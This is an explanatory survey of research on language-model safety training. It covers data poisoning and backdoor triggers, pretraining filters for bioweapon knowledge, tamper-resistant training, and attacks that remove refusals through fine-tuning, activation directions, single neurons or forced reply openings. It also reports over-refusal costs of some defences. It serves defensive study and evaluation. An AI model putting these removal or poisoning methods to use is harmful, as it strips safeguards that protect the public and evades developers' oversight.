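Developers can also add safety examples to the harmless data to train the model to refuse while it learns the task. DataRx shows that this can backfire. When the researchers added one random example from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, for every 100 task examples, the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B was 59.2%, compared with 20.2% without safety examples. They attribute this to poor-quality examples in BeaverTails. Random examples from another dataset, Aegis, helped.

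DataRx looks for examples that supply what the model lacks. It first records the model's activations for 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 compliant answers, and averages each set. For any request and reply d, the refusal score at one layer is

s(d) = cos(activations of d, average refusal) − cos(activations of d, average compliant answer),

and the overall score R is the average over all layers. The program then lets the model answer each request in the safety dataset and calculates

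R(dataset's refusal) − R(model's own answer).

Suppose the dataset's refusals to two requests both score 0.40. The model's own answer to the first request scores −0.30, so the gap is 0.70. The model already refuses the second request, and its refusal scores 0.35, so the gap is 0.05. The program chooses the first because the second would only repeat what the model already does.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests. Safety examples made up about 1% of the data:

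| Model | Safety dataset | No safety examples | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Aegis | 20.2% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Aegis | 19.1% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Aegis | 78.8% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

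Some of DataRx's improvement over random choice comes from considering only harmful requests paired with refusals, whereas the random examples could include anything in the dataset. Another method that also kept only refusals, and balanced them across types of harm, gave Llama an attack success rate of 27.9% with BeaverTails and 6.0% with Aegis. Measuring the gap therefore made a large difference with BeaverTails, the poorer dataset, but only a small one with Aegis.

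Task performance usually changed by no more than about two percentage points. But in tests with school mathematics, over-refusal on XSTest generally rose as the attack success rate fell. With BeaverTails, adding larger shares of random safety examples made the models less safe.

One example can repair a model completely, yet dozens of carefully chosen ones mixed into the training data leave Mistral with a rate of 30% or more. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different versions of Mistral, different judges and different requests. Timing probably also contributes to the difference, since examples in the mixture compete with task examples until training ends, while a repair comes last and no later training undoes it. The lack of a test for renewed damage is therefore an important gap.

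### Poisoned examples and model size

An attacker can also hide a few bad examples in a much larger set of training data, which is called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the data. If the percentage needed to poison a model were constant, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

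Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but it did not work with 100.

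At about 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of about 22 while the number of documents stayed the same, so as training collections grow, a person who wants to poison one needs to control a smaller share of it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

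An earlier paper, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), found that larger models needed more poisoned data. In its fine-tuning experiments, models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters needed about 3%, 5% and 10% of the data to be poisoned before a backdoor worked reliably. All three models trained on the same 16,000 examples, so they needed about 480, 800 and 1,600 poisoned examples, and dataset size cannot explain the increase.

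The trend is less regular than it looks from these three figures. In the largest model, the success rate was 96.5% with 3% poisoned data, 50.3% with 5% and 100% with 10%. If the 5% result was a chance failure, the largest model needed hardly more poisoned data than the others. The backdoor was also more complicated than the one that produced gibberish, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether models need more examples to learn complex behaviour.

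The two studies also varied different things. Souly and colleagues compared model sizes only when training from scratch. In fine-tuning, they varied the amount of clean data. Their results are strong evidence that extra clean data does little to weaken the poisoning, and that model size made little difference up to 13 billion parameters in training from scratch. Because they did not fine-tune models of different sizes from the same family, the study does not show whether a larger model needs more poisoned examples in fine-tuning.

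Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from initial training would survive until a model's release. In a separate test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, and they did not put their models through realistic safety training afterwards. The one-example repair is somewhat encouraging because it reduced the attack success rate of a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B from 92.7% to zero, even with the trigger present. However, that backdoor came from fine-tuning, and it is not known whether the repair would work on one learned in initial training.

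## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A few examples can undo a model's refusals because the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests is still in its weights. Developers can instead try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the text used for pretraining, the long first stage of training. The finished model then contains less dangerous knowledge, even if it stops refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filtered models withstood far more hostile fine-tuning than models protected after pretraining. Later studies found that the size of this advantage depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and that anyone with suitable data can undo the filtering with little effort.

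### Filtering the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of a mixture richer in scientific papers and instructions. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data.
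2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The term search takes very little computation and cleared 91.6% of the web documents, so the classifier had to process only the rest. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took just 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

A strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the search flagged, which was 8.4% of the web text and 9.4% of the later mixture. A milder version treated the web text the same way but used the classifier on the later mixture, removing 5.0% of it. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

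On a set of labelled documents, the term search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Relevant documents are presumably rarer on the web than in that set, so most of what the strict filter removed was probably harmless.

### What the filtered models knew

The main test was the biology part of WMDP. Its questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and some are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% by chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a version that presents each answer separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it.

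| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance when the answer choices were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, the two filters removed only 42% and 50% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, though some of the remaining margin may reflect skill at guessing. The filters had little effect on general ability, and the milder one had almost none on MMLU.

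The unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a weak model, which may be easier than keeping it out of a strong one.

Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin above chance by a third, with no significant loss on other tests. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents gave no benefit when they added it as a second filtering stage, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial ones.

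### Ten thousand steps compared with ten examples

To test whether the effect of filtering would last, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. A step is one update of the weights, and each step here used about 30,500 tokens. Both numbers matter because 10,000 steps on short passages would teach a model much less. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly weakened the other safeguards.

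By contrast, ten examples were enough to weaken the refusals of one of OpenAI's models. But tests of refusal measure whether a model complies, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether their models answered correctly. Their models had no refusal training to undo. A filtered chat model with its refusals removed might agree to help and then get the facts wrong.

Learning facts also takes more information than changing a habit, because knowing a fact about one virus helps little with questions about another. The answer to a four-choice question carries up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the answers to 868 unrelated questions carry up to 1,736 bits. Whether to refuse harmful requests in general is closer to a single yes-or-no choice, which is why one example of a refusal can change how a model responds to hundreds of other requests.

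The ten examples were enough to succeed, whereas 10,000 steps was only where the test ended, and that is not much training in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in a protein model would cost less than $100 in computing if a suitable dataset already exists. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and they expect the data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and their accompanying papers cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

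### How the measure changes the count

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured durability differently. They removed medical documents from the training data, as a safe substitute for dangerous ones, and counted how many tokens of medical papers the filtered model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tested a second safeguard, suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model is trained for one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes their text less probable.

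| Model parameters | Tokens to catch up, filtering alone | Tokens to catch up, filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as durable as filtering alone. But even 2.09 million tokens is less than 1% of the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data.

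A count of tokens means little without the test that defines recovery, so this difference doesn't mean that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* was thousands of times better. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts every word of a medical paper, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* used questions about particular facts. The two studies also used different models and covered different subjects.

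A model can also lack information and still learn it quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a very simple model. Its input x is either 1 or −1, its answer is a × x, and the correct answer is x. When a = 0, the answer is always 0 and reveals nothing about the task. The training error is

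½(a − 1)²,

and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so a single update of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model had learned nothing about the task, but its input already contained everything it needed.

The proof shows that keeping knowledge out of a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it later. It does not show that filtering is useless, because real facts about pathogens are not usually so easy to derive. In short fine-tuning runs on the *Deep Ignorance* models, Rosati and colleagues also found conditions in which the filtered model's advantage disappeared.

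### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. It tries to make later harmful fine-tuning fail, or damage the model so much that the result is of little use. Some versions build on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. One such method, RMU, pushes the activations for text on an unwanted subject towards a random vector and keeps other activations close to their original values. Circuit breaking, the main comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, makes the activations for harmful text point at right angles to their original direction.

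Independent tests have found that these safeguards do not last long. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) retested six defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that they weakened as training continued. Developers have tested their own methods under different conditions, so *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

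The advantage of document filtering varies between studies. It was tenfold in *Deep Ignorance* but much smaller in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which also used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. In that paper's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing a finer filter, which removed individual medical tokens, took 13 times as many.

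### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

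A search tool can supply the missing text in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little danger, because a user could search for the text themselves. This argument is weaker for a capable model, which might combine and explain sources the user could not understand alone.

The provider of a hosted model can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied information. The provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. An open-weight developer can't control what people put in the prompt.

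### Knowledge that is also useful

Filtering works best when a dangerous subject overlaps little with useful ones, which is rarely true of biology. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* points out that a model cannot learn biology without encountering some virology. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics", and the strict filter excluded any document containing at least two listed terms. A model trained this way may do well on general tests but still be a poor assistant for a vaccine researcher.

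Glarou and Jaggi measured how much filtering out medical documents damaged a model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their measure of error was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a higher number is worse. In their largest model, the filtering raised this error by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones.

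Removing tokens instead of whole documents does less damage to the model's other knowledge. A classifier marks the medical tokens, and the training program either ignores them when it calculates the error or replaces them with a blank marker. A history article with one paragraph about a disease then loses only that paragraph. Rathi and Radford found that this method preserved more of the model's ability in biology than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical ability. But it cannot help when the same sentence is useful to both a doctor and an attacker, a problem that also arises in cybersecurity.

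Developers could also make two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during pretraining. Developers can then delete those parameters before a public release and keep the complete model for trusted users.

Filtering is less suited to preventing harmful tendencies, which do not depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Similarly, in *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained without any images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time, and further training on safe images raised this to 25.3%.

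Rathi and Radford found that how well a model learns to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data depends on the filter. After training to refuse medical questions, models with medical tokens removed from their data refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model with whole documents removed refused medical and other questions at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models with tokens removed learned to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging harm.

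### Larger models

There is some evidence that filtering removes more capability from larger models. Rathi and Radford compared the computation used by each filtered model with that used by an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. Their largest filtered models had needed about 30 times as much computation with document filtering and more than 7,000 times as much with token filtering, and both ratios grew with model size.

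Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

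However, fine-tuning on the removed proteins reversed even the larger losses, restoring the filtered models' performance at every size. Larger models needed more computation, partly because they use more for each token, but fine-tuning the largest still cost only $47 to $79. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone did not increase with model size.

Larger models may also be better at learning from what a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering and how far they can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text. The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues give some reason for concern, because what mattered in them was the number of bad documents, not their share of the data. A filter that misses 2% of relevant documents lets through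 ten times as many when the collection is ten times as large. But those experiments planted backdoors, which are much simpler than scientific knowledge, so the comparison may not hold.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had less than 1% as many parameters as Kimi K2, and the filtered language models trained by Rathi and Radford and by Glarou and Jaggi were all even smaller. Companies that train large models could provide better evidence, but O'Brien and colleagues found that those that reported filtering harmful data did not say exactly what they removed or how well it worked. Some developers have not yet filtered for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal information, but lists detection of individual harms as future work.

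## Whether small changes favour defenders or attackers

Filtering the training data is the only one of the seven cases in which the defender acts before the model has the unwanted ability. In the other six, the model can already behave either way, and a small change makes one behaviour more likely. The table compares the cases. It describes the search effort in each but doesn't rank it, because there is no common unit for measuring it.

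| What is changed | How much | Search cost | Access needed | Defensive use | Hostile use | Does the defence survive if an adversary holds the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens swapped between a base model and its trained version | About 1.5–10% of a reply | A trained second model, with both models running at every token | Token probabilities | Finding where training changed the model | Undoing training, shown only in mathematics | Does not apply, since swapping is a way to measure |
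| First tokens of a reply | A few tokens to attack, 256 harmful requests to train against it | Low for both sides | Control of the reply's start to attack, training to defend | Teaching the model to recover | Starting the reply badly | Partly, but further training weakens it |
| One direction in the activations | One vector, applied at every layer and token | Sample requests and tests of candidate vectors | Activations | Adding the direction | Removing it | No, the user can leave out the addition |
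| One neuron, or a probe on one layer | One number, or a few thousand | A few hundred requests for the neuron, up to tens of thousands of examples for a probe | Activations | Detecting harmful requests | Suppressing refusal | No, the user can leave out the detector |
| Tokens chosen with a second model | About 5–80% of a reply | Training the second model | Token probabilities | Guiding a model towards refusal | Guiding it away from refusal | No, the user can run the large model alone |
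| Training examples | One to repair, ten to damage | 256 candidates for the repair, though the choice mattered little | Fine-tuning | Restoring refusals | Removing them | Untested for the one-example repair, doubtful from similar cases |
| Documents left out of the training data | About 8% of the web text | Under 1% of the training computation | Control of the first stage of training | Keeping dangerous knowledge out | Supplying the missing text | Partly, until someone trains the model on suitable data |

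### The argument for symmetry

Anyone who can add a direction to a model's activations can also remove it. Training is reversible in a similar way. Let θ be the model's weights and g the gradient of the error on an example refusal. For a small step size η, moving the weights to θ − ηg lowers the error by about η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and makes the refusal more likely. Moving them to θ + ηg raises the error by about the same amount and makes the refusal less likely.

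Token swaps can also either undo or reproduce the effect of training, and neither was consistently easier in *Sparse but Critical*. Undoing the effect took fewer tokens than reproducing it in three of the four comparisons, but more than twice as many in the fourth.

Changes of equal size can still have very unequal effects on behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request with probability p, its log-odds of refusing are ln(p / (1 − p)), or about 4.6 when p is 99%. A small change that lowers the log-odds by 4.6 reduces the refusal rate to 50%, while one that raises them by 4.6 increases it only to 99.99%. If the model has almost stopped refusing and p is 1%, the defender has more to gain, because raising the log-odds by 9.2 brings the rate back to 99%. A small change therefore tends to help whichever side is currently losing, which is consistent with refusals being easy both to remove and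 to restore.

Attackers and defenders face less similar tasks in two cases. Suppressing refusal requires changing a neuron's value, but a detector only has to read it. To filter training data, a developer has to search hundreds of billions of tokens, while an adversary needs only enough text on one subject to teach the model what the filter removed.

### Who changes the model last

If either side can reverse the other's change, the side that acts last has the advantage. For a hosted model, that is the provider, which can retrain the model after a customer fine-tunes it and check every reply. For an open-weight model, it is the user, because the developer cannot stop people from altering the weights after release. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes fine-tuning as the last stage under a developer's control.

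For example, suppose a customer fine-tunes a hosted copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples, and the provider then restores its refusals with a single safe one. The customer can send requests to the repaired model but can change it only by submitting another training job, after which the provider can repeat the repair. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, repairing 1,000 jobs would take about 20 processor hours. The only other method in their comparison that brought this model's rate to zero took 2.45 hours per job.

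Now suppose a developer applies the same repair just before releasing the weights. The model refuses harmful requests at release, but a user can download it and train it on the same 100 harmful examples, and the developer cannot repair that copy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how this training would affect the repaired model.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested this sequence with other kinds of misbehaviour. They trained one version of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to choose a wrong answer whenever the prompt hinted at it. They trained another on insecure computer code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicine to a bored user. They repaired each model either by fine-tuning it on good answers or with PEARL, which combines reinforcement learning with recovery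 training. Finally, they trained the repaired models on the original bad data again:

| Misbehaviour | Repair | Before repair | After repair | After 2,000 more bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a misleading hint | Good answers | 70.3% | 5.9% | 35.5% |
| Following a misleading hint | PEARL | 70.3% | 2.0% | 21.8% |
| Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Good answers | 29.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
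| Harmful answers to unrelated questions | PEARL | 29.5% | 1.0% | Under 2% |

PEARL usually lasted longer than fine-tuning on good answers, but in a smaller model that followed hints, fine-tuning held up better after 2,000 bad examples. Harmless training also revived some of the behaviour. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, its rate of following hints rose from 5.9% to 11.1% if it had been repaired by fine-tuning, and from 2.0% to 4.1% if it had been repaired with PEARL.

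The low figures for harmful answers are weak evidence that the repair would withstand a deliberate attacker. He and colleagues retrained that model on insecure code, which produces harmful answers only indirectly, whereas an attacker could train it directly on harmful answers. Their results do show that a developer can make a repair more durable before release, which gives the most protection against accidental damage by users who aren't trying to undo it.

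The last person to change the model may also be a defender. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own customers can apply the one-example repair afterwards, just as a provider would. The argument favours attackers only when an attacker controls the final copy.

Even the provider of a hosted model does not control everything after training, because users write the prompts. Some services also let users write the start of the reply, which *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) identifies as a safety risk after tests on commercial models. A provider can remove this feature or check replies as the model writes them, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

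### One success compared with full coverage

An attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to stop many methods without refusing ordinary requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that measured robustness therefore depends on how much effort testers put into the attack.

*TeleAI-Safety* (2025) tested defences for Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, against a range of attack methods. With a defence called RA-LLM, attacks succeeded about 13% of the time on average across 19 methods, but the most effective method succeeded 52% of the time. The average is the wrong figure for judging the defence, because an attacker who can try all 19 methods will do at least as well as the best of them.

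Repeated attempts help attackers too, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a training method meant to give a model several independent ways to refuse. In one test, a program kept making random variations of each harmful request until one succeeded or it ran out of attempts. For Llama-2-7B with this training, the success rate was 8.4% after 1,200 variations and 14.0% after 7,200. If every request were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, six times as many attempts would have raised the rate to

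1 − (1 − 0.084)⁶ ≈ 41%.

The slower rise suggests that a few requests were easy to get past the model and the rest were much harder. Without the training, the rate was already 91.4% after 1,200 variations.

The same defensive training also made the models answer fewer of XSTest's harmless requests. The share answered fell from 72% to 46% for Llama-2-7B, from 100% to 76% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 98% to 92% for Llama-3-8B. These figures come from only 50 requests, but a provider would notice a change of this size in complaints from users. An attacker doesn't care if an altered model refuses harmless requests, as long as it remains capable enough to be useful.

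How much the attacker's advantage matters depends on what counts as success. One harmful reply may be enough to embarrass a company, but a person who wants help with a long project needs many correct replies. No paid tester got answers to all eight weapons questions from a model protected by Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier. A provider may also close an account after noticing thousands of failed attempts, but nobody monitors attacks that a person tests on a downloaded model.

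### Unequal standards of evaluation

Published results may exaggerate the attacker's advantage because researchers judge attacks and defences by different standards. Youqian Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that an attack can be publishable if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, withstand many adapted attacks and preserve performance. An attack paper claims that a weakness exists, which is a narrower claim than the one a defence paper seems to make, that no attack will succeed.

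Youqian Zhang also counted the attack and defence papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security conferences and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. The overall ratio depends heavily on the choice of reviews. One review of attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another, on methods with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The counts also measure citations rather than the amount of research, and companies often keep the defences they use secret. The counts support the claim that attack research is more visible, but not that attacking is easier.

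There is good reason to test defences more strictly than attacks, because a defence that has faced only a fixed list of old attacks may fail as soon as someone studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares testing defences to computer security, where experts write attacks for a particular defence, and reports that people often find attacks that automated methods miss. Attack papers should be held to a higher standard too, by testing whether an attack works on several models, under realistic access, and without making the model useless.

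The attack that changes one neuron was tested more strictly than the one-example repair. Kazemi and colleagues tested the attack on requests they had not used to choose the neuron, and they used two judges. The repair restored refusals in five models, but nobody attacked the repaired models again.

### Sharing the cost of the search

A defender can find a safeguard once and use it to protect everyone. Zhang and colleagues used the same refusal to repair all four of their open-weight models, so a provider would not have to search again for every customer. If a search costs S, the safeguard protects n users, and each use costs c, the average cost per user is

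S/n + c.

With S = $10,000 and c = $0.01, the cost is $100.01 for 100 users but only about $0.02 for a million.

The same formula applies to an attacker who publishes an altered open-weight model. One person does the search and the training, and everyone else only has to download and run the result. As n grows, the search term becomes negligible for both sides, and the comparison depends on c. A provider has to run its detector on every exchange and repeat its repair after every training job. An altered model takes no more compute to run than the original, because the change is already in its weights.

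When a provider changes the underlying model, it has to adjust its detectors, but the change may also break an attacker's methods. If someone finds a new way past a hosted model's safeguards, the provider can fix the problem for all its users at once. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot change the copies people already have. Sharing the work of the search therefore gives defenders a real advantage only where they can also make the last change to the system in use.

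### Layered checks and detectors outside the user's reach

A provider can combine safeguards so that an attack has to get past each of them. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and either one can block a reply, together they wrongly block almost 2%. Providers can limit these false alarms by using a simple check only to select requests for a better one to examine.

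Real checks are not fully independent, because a disguised request that fools one may fool the other. If the first check misses 10% of disguised requests and the second misses half of those, together they miss 5%. The best evidence for layering is Anthropic's combination of a probe and a larger classifier, which testers seriously breached only once. However, Anthropic ran those tests on its own system. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns that results from different studies cannot be ranked, because they use different attacks, models and judges.

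Detectors are also the clearest exception to the argument for symmetry. A user who can only send text cannot switch off a probe on the provider's servers, and the probe in Any-Depth Alignment kept working after fine-tuning had weakened refusals. The main weakness of detectors is unfamiliar requests, which more varied training examples can reduce. But no improvement to a detector helps once the user can run the model without it.

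### Spreading safety across more of the model

The remaining approach is to train the weights so that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction or a few neurons. Some of a model's caution may already be spread out. In one model examined in *Perturbation Probing* (2026), disabling 50 neurons removed the usual wording of refusals, but disabling 500 did not remove warnings about harm. A warning is weaker protection than a refusal, since a model can warn a user and then help anyway.

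NeuronGuard, Gao and colleagues' method, spreads refusal across neurons. It trains a probe on every layer and identifies the 5% of neurons that contribute most to a "harmful" classification. It then sets these neurons to zero and trains the model to refuse without them. It repeats the selection every 200 steps, so when refusal comes to depend on other neurons, it sets those to zero too.

An attack that disables safety neurons succeeded 81% to 89% of the time against three undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 2% to 4% of the time with the NeuronGuard defence. When NeuronGuard used a fixed set of neurons instead of updating the set, the attack succeeded 29% of the time against the Llama model. Accuracy on the tasks the models were learning fell by one to seven percentage points. Gao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

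Their mathematical argument is less convincing than the experiment. It puts the attacker's chance of success at

1 − (1 − α)ˢ,

where s is the number of safety neurons open to attack and α is the chance of exploiting each one. With α = 0.1, the chance is 41% for five neurons and 88% for 20. In this formula, having more safety neurons makes the model weaker, because a single failure is enough. In a redundant system, an attacker would have to disable all k mechanisms. If the chance of disabling each were q, and the mechanisms were independent, the attack would succeed with probability qᵏ, which is about 3% for q = 0.5 and k = 5.

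Several components can contribute to refusal without serving as backups for one another. Kazemi and colleagues found that altering any one of three neurons in Qwen3-14B was enough to suppress refusal. A defence therefore has to ensure that the model still refuses when some of its components fail.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a training method meant to create this kind of redundancy. The method finds a refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. Each of the ten rounds removes the new direction and all earlier ones, so the model cannot fall back on a mechanism it already has. After training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate only from zero to 1%. The rate reached 97% in a comparison model whose training removed only the latest direction in each round.

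The protection was weaker against changes the training had not covered. Finding a new direction in the finished Llama model and removing it raised the rate to 17%, compared with 93% for the original model. When a reply began with 5 to 25 tokens of compliance, the protected model continued harmfully in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases. Redundancy among directions did little to prevent this because the model's refusals still depended on how the reply began.

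Both methods make it harder to disable refusal by editing a model's activations or neurons. Neither study tested whether the protection survives harmful fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can try instead.

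## What cheap removal of safeguards means for misuse

Anyone who holds a model's weights can probably find a way to stop it from refusing, but the altered model causes harm only if someone uses it with harmful intent. The model must also still be capable enough to help, and its help has to go beyond what the person could find elsewhere. The person then has to do whatever practical work the model cannot do. The experiments on small changes show how easily refusals disappear and how much ability survives, but they provide little evidence about the other conditions.

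### The steps between an altered model and harm

Suppose that someone asks a model for help with an attack. The chance that the attack succeeds is roughly

chance that the model answers × chance that the answer is good enough × chance that the person completes the work.

With made-up values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02, the chance of success is 0.1%. Removing the model's refusals raises the first value to 1 and the chance of success to 1%, a tenfold increase, although 99% of attempts still fail. The increase is much smaller if the person has another source of help. If a web search would have given them a 0.8% chance, the altered model raises it only to 1%.

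| Condition for harm | Effect of an easy way to remove refusals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person who intends harm | Indirect, since ease may attract people who would not otherwise try | Mostly anecdotes |
| A capable model | None, since this depends on what developers release | Good for cyberattacks, weaker for biology |
| Ability kept after the alteration | Direct | Good for small models |
| Help not available elsewhere | None | Weak |
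| Practical work | None | Good for simulated computer networks, thin for real attacks |

How much practical work remains after safeguards are removed depends on the harm. With synthetic images of child sexual abuse, the output is itself the harm, and the evidence of misuse is clearest. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such material. A biological attack is at the other extreme, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In a cyberattack, an AI agent can do some of the practical work.

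The hardest part to measure is how much a model adds to what attackers can get from other sources. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that web searches and weaker models without safeguards could solve most existing misuse tests, so a high score on such a test does not show that a model adds anything.

### Ability after alteration

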